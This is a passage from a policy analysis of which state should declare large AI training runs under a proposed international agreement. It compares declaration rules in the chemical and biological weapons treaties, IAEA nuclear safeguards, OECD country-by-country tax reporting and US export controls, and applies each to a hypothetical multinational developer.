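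Most of the 52 states probably have no large AI developer, but a developer could incorporate in one of them. Small states that attract foreign companies differ in their legislation. In the 2024 tables, the Bahamas had named an authority to deal with the OPCW but had none of the listed legislation, while Belize had all of it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Grammatically, jurisdiction and control apply to the development or production itself, since the article does not use the word "place". This resembles Miotti's phrase about activities under a party's jurisdiction.

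One could argue that Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention covers nationals abroad. A state has legislative jurisdiction over its nationals everywhere, so what they do in another country is in a sense "under its jurisdiction". The same argument would cover companies, because Article IV does not mention natural persons. On this reading, the biological treaty imposes a wider duty than the later and more precise Chemical Weapons Convention.

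The parties do not seem to have read Article IV of the biological treaty that way. The Harvard Sussex Program is an academic group that studies these weapons, and its *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* of biological and chemical weapons crimes finds that only the chemical treaty explicitly requires states to apply criminal law to their nationals abroad. At their 1991 review meeting, the parties to the biological treaty urged each other to consider extending their laws to nationals abroad, and they did so again in 2006. They would hardly have needed to urge this if they had thought Article IV already required it. Australia had already gone further on its own, with a 1976 law that applies to its citizens abroad.

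Article IV of the biological treaty leaves each state to decide what measures are necessary. CBW Events, a website that reports on the treaty's meetings, remarks that without effective implementation any treaty is "essentially just a declaration of intent". The treaty also has no body like the OPCW and does not require its parties to declare laboratories. They exchange information about some laboratories each year under a later political arrangement. Negotiators who want a working system of declarations have to look at the chemical treaty.

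### How a multinational chemical company is declared

The chemical treaty bases declarations on plant sites, so a company's nationality does not determine which state declares. BASF, for example, is a German company with large sites at Ludwigshafen in Germany, Antwerp in Belgium and Nanjing in China. If each site has a plant that the treaty covers, Germany, Belgium and China each declare the plant on their own territory, and Germany does not have to declare anything for Antwerp or Nanjing.

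Information reaches the OPCW in three steps:

1. National law requires whoever operates a plant to report what it produces, processes or consumes. The OPCW's *National implementing legislation*, a checklist for governments, applies this requirement to both natural and legal persons.
2. The company reports to the National Authority, the office that each state must designate for dealing with the organisation. By July 2025, every party except Somalia had one.
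3. The National Authority sends the state's declarations to the OPCW, both when the state joins and every year afterwards.

The declaration names the company that operates the site, but the company's nationality does not affect which state files. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules and sets a quantity for each kind above which a state must declare the site. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, a state must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year.

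This arrangement gives the declaration duty to a government that can enforce it. Its officials can visit the plant, question the staff, fine the operator and let international inspectors in. The OPCW counted 118 states whose laws fully provide for inspectors' access.

The definition of a plant site uses "control" in yet another way. Several plants in one locality form a single site if they are "under one operational control", meaning that the same operator runs them. The treaty doesn't group plants in different countries, even if they share an operator. States also report national totals for some chemicals, which add up the output of different companies within one state, but nobody has to add up one company's output across several states.

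A chemical company could therefore make 60 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical without declaring a plant, by making 20 tonnes in each of three countries. This is tolerable for chemicals because each plant has only 20 tonnes, and anyone who wanted all 60 in one place would have to ship them. A training run split the same way is different because the computers in all three countries contribute to one model, and the developer can copy the whole model anywhere.

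Site-based declaration also relies on the operator knowing what the plant makes. A chemical manufacturer knows this even when it works under contract for another firm, because its own staff run the process. But a company that rents out computers may know only how many chips a customer used and for how long.

### When a state answers for a private firm

Under both the chemical treaty and MIRI's Article IV, private firms would carry out most of the regulated activity, but only states would owe duties to one another. A firm's conduct is not normally treated as the state's. Dahlitz presents this as settled law and quotes an early draft by the International Law Commission. The Commission's final articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001, include exceptions for a company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity (Article 5), and for a company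 that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).

"Control" in Article 8 means the state's control over particular conduct, so owning the company is not enough by itself. A training run could count as State C's own act if its ministry of defence instructed the laboratory to train the model, but not if the laboratory trained a commercial model under a government licence.

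Ordinarily, then, a state answers for its own failure to act on the firm's conduct. One example Dahlitz cites is the Janes case of the 1920s, in which a dismissed worker in Mexico killed the American manager of a mine and the Mexican authorities let him get away. A joint American and Mexican claims commission held Mexico liable for failing to pursue the killer, and treated that failure as a separate wrong from the killing.

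An agreement that creates a declaration duty has to settle what counts as a breach. Dahlitz thought that most arms control treaties impose strict liability, so a state is in breach if the prohibited act occurs, even if the state was careful. MIRI's Article IV can be read this way, because it requires each party to report the runs and makes no exception for runs that a party could not have known about. The opening words of Article VII in the chemical treaty instead require "the necessary measures". Under a duty modelled on them, a state would not be in breach if it passed a proper reporting law, enforced it and was still deceived by a firm.

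The difference matters a great deal to State D. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, also among Dahlitz's examples, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. But the Court refused to assume that a state knows about everything on its territory merely because it controls it. If the duty were strict and covered the whole run, State D would be in breach because of facts held in States B and C. A sensible government would either refuse the duty or demand far more information from every data centre customer.

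### The site-based method applied to the example firm

Suppose the parties copied the chemical weapons treaty's method and required each host state to declare any data centre that performs more than 10^26 FLOP for a single run. No host state has more than 0.9×10^26 FLOP of the run on its territory, so no party has anything to declare, and neither would State E if it joined. The run of 2×10^26 FLOP goes undeclared even though every party has followed the rule.

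If the threshold applies to each site separately, the largest possible undeclared run grows with the number of sites. Three data centres can perform 3×10^26 FLOP between them without any one site passing 10^26, and ten can perform 10^27. A firm can do this within one country, because two data centres in State D would count as two sites.

Splitting a run takes some engineering effort, because computers working on the same model at the same time must keep exchanging results. But Google has already trained a model across more than one data centre, and the parts of a run need not happen at the same time. The firm could train in State D for some weeks, save a checkpoint, copy it to State E and continue there.

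The parties might lower the threshold for each site to 10^25 FLOP. States C and D would then both file, but the international body could add their shares only if it knew that they belonged to the same run. State E's share would still be missing. A firm could also keep each site below the new threshold by spreading the work over twenty sites. At the chip speeds used for the example firm, about 1,150 H100 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so host states would also have to report many jobs that are not part of a run above 10^26.

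### Wording that would close the gap

A better rule would count the whole run and assign it to a state that can find out the total. Article VII(1)(a) offers a way to do this because it applies to persons on a state's territory who undertake an activity, whereas the declarations are based on sites. The two approaches give the same result for a chemical plant, where the workers and the equipment are in the same place. In the example, however, the people who start and supervise the run are in State C, while nine tenths of the computation takes place elsewhere. A rule based on the persons who conduct a run would make State C responsible for all of it, rather than the one tenth it would answer for under a site-based rule.

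Paragraph (c) could also be widened to include companies. Dahlitz expected later arms control agreements to follow the chemical treaty's precedent, perhaps with better wording, and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows one possibility. Its Article 9 covers banned activities "undertaken by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". "Persons" here is not limited to human beings. But it leaves open when a company is under a state's control, so an AI agreement would do better to name the link. A clause might read:

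> Each party shall require any natural or legal person who conducts a training run from its territory, and any company incorporated under its law that conducts a training run anywhere, to declare that run. The threshold applies to all computation in the run, wherever it takes place.

For the example firm, both halves of the first sentence lead to State C if the laboratory conducts the run. The agreement would still need to define "conducts" and set an order of priority in case the parent also counts as conducting the run, which would bring in State A.

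Host states would still have a smaller role. Each could require its data centre operators to ask customers for the run's declaration number and to report the computation they supplied under it. The international body could then compare State C's total with the reports from data centres in States C and D. Those reports would cover 1.1×10^26 FLOP, or 55% of the run, and the rest would depend on the firm's own figures unless State E agreed to help. State D would no longer have to work out the size of the whole run by itself.

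Like the incorporation test, the clause fails if the firm moves the laboratory to State E and incorporates it there. To make State A or State B declare the run, the agreement would have to treat the parent's control of a foreign subsidiary as a link between the run and those states, which the chemical weapons treaty does not do.

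## Who declares research under nuclear safeguards

Nuclear research resembles a training run more closely than a chemical plant does, because one project can involve organisations in several countries. Since 1997 many states have agreed to declare such research to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN organisation that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under one of the two rules they follow, a state declares research that its government is involved in, wherever the work takes place.

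### Why counting material was not enough

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. The agreements that set out these safeguards follow a 1972 model known as INFCIRC/153, according to Kerr and Nikitin's memorandum for the US Congress, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (2017). The model covers nuclear material in all peaceful activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

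"Control" here applies to an activity, whereas in the chemical weapons treaty it applies to a place. A state that directed a nuclear project in a rented building abroad would be responsible for the material there, even if it had no authority over the building. But the state itself must have control, so State B's government in the example would not be responsible merely because managers there control the firm's work.

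*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, recounts how the model agreement failed in Iraq. IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared facilities but missed a secret weapons programme that came to light in 1991. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they inspected. The agreement largely confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave the IAEA little information about anything else.

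The IAEA's members responded with the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), which a state can adopt alongside its existing agreement. By October 2017, 129 of these protocols were in force. Among other things, they require states to declare research that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) justifies this on the grounds that engineers can develop uranium-enrichment centrifuges to an advanced level before putting any uranium in them. Inspectors who counted only nuclear material would not detect the work until the technology was nearly ready.

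Training an AI model likewise requires no controlled substance. The guidelines cover even work done only on a computer, such as a simulation, if it serves the development of a listed nuclear process, but they exclude basic research. An AI agreement would not need to separate basic research from development, because the threshold in FLOP determines which runs are covered.

### State-linked research and private research

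The protocol divides research without nuclear material between two articles:

| | Article 2.a.(i) | Article 2.b.(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the state | "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state | None of these |
| Place | "carried out anywhere" | "carried out anywhere in" the state |
| Subject | Seven areas, from uranium conversion to reactors and some kinds of waste | Enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste |
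| Duty | The state "shall provide" a declaration | The state "shall make every reasonable effort to provide" the information |

The model protocol leaves a blank for the state's name, so each state promises to declare the research that it funds or controls itself. Another state's funding does not create this duty. In the European Union, the nuclear community Euratom files some of the declarations, but the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which also covers other member states, leaves declarations of state-linked research to "the State concerned".

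The guidelines, which are not binding, read Article 2.a.(i) broadly. They apply it wherever the state is involved, and their examples of involvement are ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing. They also contain sample declarations by an invented country, Ruritania:

- A private sponsor pays for a study of laser enrichment at a government laboratory. Ruritania declares it under Article 2.a.(i).
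- Private utilities and a ministry together sponsor a reactor simulation at a university. This also comes under Article 2.a.(i).
- Ruritanian government specialists join a study of nuclear waste in another country, Uratopia, where the work takes place. Ruritania declares it under Article 2.a.(i) and gives the Uratopian address.
- A private company in Ruritania develops lasers for enriching uranium. Ruritania declares this under Article 2.b.(i).

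The same university also appears under Article 2.b.(i), for other projects. Which article applies depends on the state's link to the project, so an AI developer could have one training run under each article.

If a project has several locations, the state makes a separate entry for each organisation and place, including those in other countries. It must name the organisation that does the work but need not name the parent organisation. Uratopia would presumably declare the joint waste study too, because its atomic energy commission takes part. The IAEA could match the two declarations, since each state has to identify its foreign partner.

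### Why the negotiators separated them

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the same *Review*, trace its successive drafts. The earliest required a state to describe all research related to the nuclear fuel cycle "to the extent known to" it, without separating public from private research.

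Germany had already objected at the IAEA's board in December 1995, pointing out that "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science" planned and paid for such work, and that most of it needed no registration or licence. Germany asked which information a government had to supply without fail. In June 1996 Japan added that governments could not usually obtain this information from private firms or guarantee that it was correct.

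Germany and Belgium then proposed to make the duty subject to national law. The IAEA's secretariat replied that this would allow a state to neutralise the protocol through its own legislation. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the duty to report research that involved no nuclear material. Japan suggested a separate paragraph under which a state would make "every reasonable effort" to report research in the most sensitive fields.

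Germany argued in October 1996 that automatic reporting should apply only where the government was involved. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the weaker paragraph, Article 2.b.(i). But the committee accepted that ordinary regulation, such as industrial safety rules, did not give governments enough authority to obtain the information. The chairman's next draft moved all private research there, and nobody objected when the committee met again in January 1997. By then Germany was telling Algeria that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the protocol.

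Mexico still thought the phrase "every reasonable effort" was too imprecise and feared loopholes. Britain wanted a shared understanding that the phrase imposed a serious obligation. The chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it meant "a very serious effort".

Two small wording changes between the chairman's draft and the final Article 2.a.(i) matter for a multinational. The draft covered state-linked research "carried out anywhere in" the state, and it was enough for the state to have "authorized" the research. The final text drops "in", so it also covers research abroad, and adds "specifically" before "authorized". Rosenthal and colleagues describe the chairman's later changes to this article as editorial.

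### The example firm as a private developer

Suppose an AI agreement copied both articles and applied them to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If no government is involved in the example firm's run, Article 2.b.(i) would require State C to declare it, because the staff design and start the run there. States A and B would have no duty to declare it, because no one carries out the research at the registered office or the managers' offices.

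State D's duty to declare is less clear, because its computers do part of the work and the guidelines call for an entry for each location. But the sample entry for the reactor simulation lists the university department as the location and doesn't mention where the computers are. This suggests that the relevant location is the team's address, although the drafters may have assumed that the computers were in the same building.

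State C would owe only "every reasonable effort". According to the guidelines, the IAEA does not ask for information that may be beyond a state's reach, but State C's police and courts can reach the laboratory. State C could hardly claim to have made a very serious effort if it had only sent the firm a letter and received no answer.

The United States, for example, met this duty of effort with a compulsory reporting law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2017) make the owner, operator or senior manager of a location responsible for reporting to the government, which compiles the national declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), a bulletin for firms and universities, confirms that they must report privately funded work in the three sensitive fields.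 The regulations apply to "all persons and locations in the United States", so they do not require an American company to report on its laboratories abroad.

A state that did less than the United States might still comply, and Mexico's objection would then apply to AI too. If State C had no reporting law and the run went undeclared, the other parties would have to argue about how much effort was reasonable, whereas under Article 2.a.(i) they would only have to show that the declaration was missing.

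Germany's reasons for the weaker duty are also less persuasive for AI. Germany had many research bodies that its government did not license, but a government can find out which few companies can afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Private companies also carry out most of the largest training runs, so the weaker duty would apply to most of the runs that the agreement is about. The weaker duty would suit State D better, because a host state may know little about the run.

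If the firm moved its laboratory to State E, Article 2.b.(i) would give the private run to no party at all.

### When a government pays

Suppose instead that State B's government pays for part of the run. Article 2.a.(i) then requires State B to declare it, with separate entries for the laboratory in State C and the computers in States C, D and E. State B would still have to declare the run if the laboratory moved to State E, because the duty follows from the funding wherever the work takes place. The government could also make full disclosure a condition of the payment, which would give it leverage over the firm even outside its territory.

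But State B could not let inspectors into a data centre in State E. The protocol gives the IAEA access to declared research locations to resolve a question or inconsistency, but a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For a training run, State B might hand over the firm's copies of the chip logs, which are weaker evidence than a visit.

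State C would also remain responsible. Article 2.b.(i) of its own protocol excludes only research linked to State C itself, so State C must still declare the run even though State B funds it. Both governments would then declare the same run, State B under a strict duty and State C under a duty to make every reasonable effort. This duplication does little harm if both declarations carry the same reference number.

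The protocol sets no minimum for funding. In the sample entry for the reactor simulation, the ministry was only one of several sponsors, which suggests a modest grant would be enough. It is unclear whether a tax credit, cheap electricity or free time on a public supercomputer would count. An AI agreement would need to list the kinds of support that count and probably set a minimum amount. Otherwise, a small research grant could make a government answerable for a commercial run it knows little about.

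Governments may also want to keep some of the runs they fund secret. The American version of the protocol lets the United States leave activities "of direct national security significance" undeclared. The UK Government (2018) agreed to declare state-linked research only if it is done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, China and Russia likewise accepted only measures relevant to their links with such states.

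These exceptions are justified in the nuclear field because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all four countries as nuclear-weapon states and safeguards mainly serve to find weapons programmes elsewhere. This reasoning does not apply to an agreement under which the United States and China want to know about each other's largest training runs. Article 2.a.(i) works best for government-funded runs, and an exception for national security would remove many of them.

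### Whether a licence is specific authorisation

State C might require developers to get a licence before a large run. If the licence counts as specific authorisation, the run falls under Article 2.a.(i) instead of Article 2.b.(i), and State C has an unqualified duty to declare it.

Counting licensing as state involvement has good support. The guidelines list it as an example, and the chairman of the negotiations agreed with Britain that Article 2.a.(i) included all research linked in any way to the state. But the guidelines are not binding, and the word "specifically" must exclude some kinds of permission. The committee had also accepted that general regulation does not give a government enough authority over private research.

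The answer should depend on what the official has approved:

- A permit for a named run, issued after officials have read the plan, is specific authorisation on any sensible reading.
- A general licence to work as an AI developer is doubtful. The guidelines seem to include it, but the official has approved the firm without considering this run.
- A building permit or safety certificate for the data centre in State D authorises the building and not the run.
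- A duty to notify the government authorises nothing if the firm may start without an answer.

Tacit approval is an intermediate case. If State C's regulator treated 30 days of silence as consent, as under Article IV of the web draft, its lawyers could argue that the regulator had not authorised any specific activity by staying silent.

A permit for each run would solve the problem Germany raised, because the application would give State C the information it needs for the declaration. But Article 2.a.(i) also gives governments a reason to avoid issuing permits, because a state that requires them takes on the strict duty, while one that doesn't owes only reasonable effort. If State B also required permits for its companies' runs abroad, both states would owe a full declaration.

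An AI agreement could remove the incentive by requiring every party to license large runs conducted from its territory. It could instead impose the strict duty on State C whether or not the run is private, and keep "every reasonable effort" for host states such as State D. Licensing would also let State C forward the application before the run begins. States update their nuclear research declarations only once a year, and on that schedule a run that started on 1 January might not appear in a declaration until 15 May of the following year.

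## Tax rules that make the ultimate parent report for the whole group

Tax law, unlike the chemical and nuclear rules, treats a parent's control of a foreign subsidiary as a link to the parent's own state. For financial years from 2016, the ultimate parent of a large multinational must report to one tax authority on the whole group, including companies in other countries. The rules come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, and more than 140 countries and territories have agreed to follow them.

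Tax law keeps apart three questions that the phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" runs together:

| Question | Usual test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the company resident? | Incorporation or management | That state may tax its worldwide income |
| Where does it have a taxable presence? | A fixed place of business | That state may tax the profit made there |
| Who reports for the group? | Consolidated accounts | One company files for all the others |

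### Residence when two states claim the company

The OECD Model Tax Convention is a template for tax treaties between two states. Article 4 of the 2017 text, *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income*, treats a company as resident in a state whose law taxes it because of its residence, "place of management or any other criterion of a similar nature". The United States uses incorporation as its test, while Britain accepts either incorporation or central management. If State A uses the American test and State B the British one, the example firm's parent is resident in both.

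Until 2017 the Model settled such cases with a fixed test, the company's place of effective management. The commentary defined this as the place where people in substance make the key decisions for the business as a whole. For the example firm that is State B. But the OECD records that Argentina, Russia, Vietnam and three other states take the test to mean practical day-to-day management, wherever the overriding control lies. The two readings could place a firm in different countries if its board meets in one and its managers work in another.

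The draft of the 2017 revision, OECD (2017), lists a change to this tie-breaker. The two tax authorities must now "endeavour" to agree on one state, considering where the company is effectively managed, where it is incorporated and any other relevant factors. The OECD made the change because some companies had used dual residence to avoid tax. If the authorities fail to agree, the company loses the treaty's tax relief except for any they agree to allow, so it has a strong reason to help them. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS* adds the new rule to existing treaties, but states may opt out, and both versions remain in use.

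The new rule is harder to cheat but would suit training runs badly. On the day a run starts, States A and B may not have agreed which of them should receive the developer's declaration. The OECD explains that the Model's general dispute procedure lets a taxpayer request arbitration of issues still unresolved after two years. Even if that procedure covered this question, a 100-day run would have ended long before then. The developer also would not suffer if the two states could not agree.

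### Presence and rented computers

A company resident in one state pays tax on its business profits in another only if it has a permanent establishment there. Article 5 of the Model defines this as a fixed place of business through which the company carries on its work. In the 1990s tax authorities began to ask whether a computer could be such a place. *The Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (OECD, 2000) proposed the answer that the OECD's commentary still broadly gives.

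A website cannot be a place of business because it is only software and data. A server has a physical location, so it can be one even if nobody works there, as a summary by San José State University notes. To qualify, the server must stay in one location for long enough. The firm must have it at its disposal, for example by owning or leasing it and operating it, and must use it for a core part of the business.

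A customer who pays a provider to host a website normally does not meet the test of disposal, even if the customer chose the location, because the provider operates the machine and the customer buys a service. The same reasoning applies to a developer that rents computing capacity from a cloud provider, which installs and repairs the chips and can move the work between machines. It does not apply to a developer that leases a hall full of servers and sends its own engineers to run them.

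Large training contracts can fall between these two cases. The example firm's roughly 10,500 chips in State D may be reserved for it alone, though someone else maintains them. The length of the run also counts against a permanent establishment because, according to the OECD's commentary, states have not normally found one where a place of business lasted less than six months. Building sites have an explicit minimum of twelve months in the OECD Model and six in the United Nations (2019) model.

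Britain rejects the server rule. *Non-residents trading in the UK*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, states that a server alone cannot be a permanent establishment, whether the business owns or rents it. The guidance concerns firms that sell through websites, so it does not settle how Britain would treat a training run.

Staff who work from home in another country raise a similar question. The 2025 update of the Model, OECD (2025), clarifies when a worker's home counts as the employer's place of business. It generally does not if the worker spends less than half of their working time there over twelve months.

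Permanent establishment would be a poor test of which state is responsible. State D could gain or lose responsibility for the same computation because the firm replaced a lease with a service contract. The test is also meant to divide a company's profit between countries, whereas a declaration has to treat the training run as a whole.

### How country-by-country reporting works

In 2015 the OECD completed a set of measures against multinationals that move profit to low-tax countries. Tax authorities could usually see only the part of a group in their own country. Country-by-country reporting lets them see the rest.

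The duty to report country by country applies to groups with consolidated revenue of at least 750 million euros in the previous year. The US threshold is 850 million dollars, according to RSM. The ultimate parent files the report with the tax authority of the state where it is resident, within twelve months of the end of the financial year. The report breaks down revenue, profit, tax, capital, employees and tangible assets by country, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). The tax authority then sends the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the group operates, if they have an agreement to exchange such reports.

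A subsidiary's state normally has to wait for that copy. Under the OECD's model legislation, it may demand the report from the subsidiary in any of three situations:

1. The parent's state does not require the parent to file.
2. The two states have a treaty that permits exchanges of tax information, but no agreement in force for exchanging these reports.
3. The parent's state has such an agreement but has suspended the exchange improperly or persistently failed to send reports. The rules call this a systemic failure.

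Without these limits, every country with a subsidiary could demand its own copy. The second condition also prevents a state from requiring local filing until it has negotiated an information treaty with the parent's state.

The group can avoid local filing demands from several states by appointing a surrogate parent, another company in the group that files in place of the ultimate parent. The surrogate's state must itself require reports, have agreements to exchange them with the states that would otherwise demand one, and have no systemic failure in exchanging them. A group therefore cannot satisfy the rule by filing in a country that does not share the report.

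Two other tax rules would be useful in an AI agreement. A country can require each subsidiary to tell its local tax authority in advance which company will report for the group and where. Under European Union law, a subsidiary that has to file locally must ask its parent for any information it lacks. If the parent refuses, the subsidiary files what it has and reports the refusal to the authority.

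### Consolidated accounts as the test of the ultimate parent

The reporting rules identify the ultimate parent through consolidated accounts, which combine the figures of a parent and all the companies it controls as though they were one business. The ultimate parent is the company that must prepare these accounts for the group and that no other company must include in its own. The test also covers a company that would have to prepare them if its shares traded on a stock exchange, so it can apply to private companies, which several leading AI developers have been.

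Accountants consolidate a company into a group when the group's parent controls it. Control usually comes from a majority of the votes, but it can also come from other arrangements. ByteDance's parent in the Cayman Islands controls important Chinese companies through contracts instead of shares, so it consolidates them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI does not give it control, so Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's results without consolidating the company.

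State F's holding company owns exactly half of the example firm's parent, which is enough to count under some export-control rules. But owning half of the shares without control does not require the holding company to consolidate the parent's accounts, so it is not the ultimate parent. If a shareholders' agreement let it appoint most of the directors, it would probably have to consolidate, and the reporting duty would move to the holding company's state of residence.

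Under international accounting standards, a minority shareholder can control a company if the other shareholders are widely scattered, whereas American rules more often require a majority of votes. Accounting standards also exempt some investment funds from consolidating the businesses they own. An AI developer wholly owned by such a fund might therefore count as its own ultimate parent. This is tolerable for a duty to declare training runs, because the developer's managers know far more about a run than the fund does.

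### How well the reporting works

The OECD reviews each country's rules every year. The 2025 review covered 142 countries and territories, and EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025) gives the details:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Reporting law in place | More than 120 |
| Told to introduce or complete their legal framework | 22 |
| At least one recommendation new or outstanding | 58 |
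| Agreements to exchange reports | 101 |
| Exchange relationships | More than 4,900 |

The laws cover almost all groups above the threshold, because most large multinationals have parents in countries that legislated early. The first review, in 2018, covered 95 countries and territories. The ninth, the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), again covered 142.

The United States and China are both among the 58 with recommendations, but a recommendation may concern a small point. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2018) found one problem of definition in the American rules and otherwise approved them. It also urged the United States to sign more exchange agreements. RegFollower (2026) reports that 115 countries and territories had signed the multilateral exchange agreement by May 2026. The United States instead negotiates with each partner, and Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC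 Report Exchange Status with No Changes* (2026) reports that it has 53 agreements in force.

These are good results for a system about ten years old, but they measure laws, exchange arrangements and confidentiality, not how many companies file accurate figures.

### The minimum-tax return and the exception for American groups

The global minimum tax, a newer tax that aims to make large groups pay at least 15% in each country where they operate, reverses the order of filing. By default, every group company in a country that applies the tax must file a form called the GloBE Information Return. A company is exempt if the ultimate parent, or another company the group designates, files the return in a state that will exchange it.

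Central filing therefore depends on agreements between states. Greek law accepts a return filed abroad only if Greece has an exchange agreement with the filer's state. Enikos.gr's *Βουλή* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a bill before parliament in November 2026 to ratify the exchange agreement that Greece had signed in March.

The tax itself also begins with the parent. If a group's profits in some country are taxed too little, the parent's state may collect the shortfall under an income inclusion rule. If it does not, other states may do so under an undertaxed profits rule. The country where the profits arose can also collect the shortfall first, through a domestic top-up tax.

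In January 2026 the participating countries exempted groups with American parents from the first two charges. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) says the official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The exemption carried out a G7 deal made in June 2025, while Congress was considering retaliatory taxes on foreign investors. The United States was the only country recognised under the new system when Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* described it. The OECD will review the system by 2029 (Skadden, 2026).

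American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad, so they must still file the information return, though in a shorter form. In *What a relief*, Eversheds Sutherland expects that they will be unable to file it in the United States, which has not adopted the minimum-tax rules. They would have to file through a company elsewhere. The OECD adapted the form to the new arrangement in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026).

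A parent-based duty for AI would face the same political obstacles, because many leading developers have American or Chinese parents. Either government could demand special terms or stay out. But local duties have kept the tax return in use despite the American exemption. If an AI agreement copied these local duties and the United States stayed out, Britain could still require a declaration from Google DeepMind's companies in London.

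### The scheme applied to the example firm

The parties would first replace the revenue threshold with the threshold in FLOP, since a young developer can raise billions before it sells anything. They would then identify the ultimate parent. The holding company in State F does not consolidate the firm, so the parent itself has to declare the run.

States A and B could both claim the parent as a resident. Under the old tax test, it would be resident in State B. Under the 2017 test, the two states' tax authorities would have to agree. If they cannot, the minimum-tax rules provide a useful default. Under those rules, the company belongs to the state where it paid more tax that year or, if the amounts are equal, to the state where its allowance for payroll and tangible assets is larger. The parent would probably be assigned to State B on either measure, because it has managers there and only a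 registered office in State A.

State B then requires the parent to declare the whole run of 2×10^26 FLOP. The firm gains nothing by splitting the run between countries or subsidiaries, because the parent has to add the pieces together. State E's share counts even though State E is outside the agreement. If the laboratory moved to State E, State B would still be responsible.

A declaration's breakdown by country should list the actual sites of the computers rather than follow the tax form, which assigns figures to the country where a company is resident or has a permanent establishment. If the laboratory rented all the computers from cloud providers, its tax figures could all appear under State C, with none under States D and E.

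State B can in practice obtain the information through its power over the parent. The parent's managers can order the staff in State C to send the code and the totals, so State B's officials need not enter the laboratory. This is less provocative than the American embargoes, which restricted whom foreign subsidiaries could trade with, because State B would be asking its own company for information under a rule that State C had accepted.

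If State B failed to require the declaration, or the parent moved to State E, State C could demand it from the laboratory. This fallback works well here because the laboratory's staff know the full total. It would be weaker against a group whose only subsidiary in a participating state was a sales office. State D might have no group company to ask, unless the rented computers counted as a permanent establishment.

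### What a training registry would lack

Tax officials can use a group's consolidated accounts to decide which companies belong to the group and whether it passes the revenue threshold. Outside auditors have checked those accounts for most large groups. The country-by-country report does not have to match them exactly, but officials can compare the two. No comparable profession checks FLOP totals, and developers could disagree about whether to count failed steps or work repeated after a fault.

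Financial records could still help expose a false declaration. The example firm's run would use about 55 million chip-hours, which would cost about 110 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour. An auditor should be able to find that expense in the group's accounts. But the audit normally happens after the year ends, so it wouldn't prevent the run.

The tax timetable is far too slow for training runs. If a group's financial year is the calendar year, its report on a run that started on 1 January 2027 might not be due until 31 December 2028. State C also cannot wait for a systemic failure before acting. The laboratory would have to tell State C, before the run, which company would declare it. If the international body had not received a declaration by a fixed date, State C could demand one from the laboratory while there was still time.

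A central registry would need fewer exchange agreements than the tax system, because every party would deal with the same body. It would still need rules on what it could pass on to other governments. Tax authorities exchange summary figures under confidentiality rules that the OECD's members have tested for years. Training code is much more sensitive, so State D might receive only the run's reference number and the amount of computation attributed to its data centres.

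Consolidation also covers only companies in the same group. Three unrelated companies could each perform a third of the run, passing the checkpoint from one to the next, and no group would reach 10^26 FLOP. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count all the computation already used to train a checkpoint, whoever performed it, and require each company to pass on that figure with the checkpoint.

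## Headquarters, ownership and staff nationality in export controls

Export controls are also based on more than a company's place of registration, but unlike the tax rules, they do not depend on an agreement between states. They require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad, usually to keep them from particular countries. A rule based only on place of registration would defeat this aim, because a buyer from a restricted country could register a company in Singapore and order the goods through it.

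The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, therefore uses several other links:

| American rule | Link | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent | Issued 17 October 2023, in force since 17 November 2023 |
| Affiliates Rule | Listed companies own 50% or more | Published 30 September 2025, suspended from 10 November 2025 through 10 January 2027 |
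| Deemed exports | Employee's citizenship or permanent residence | Present definition in force since 1 September 2016 |
| Remote access | Headquarters of a data centre's customer or its ultimate parent | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Where the company has its headquarters

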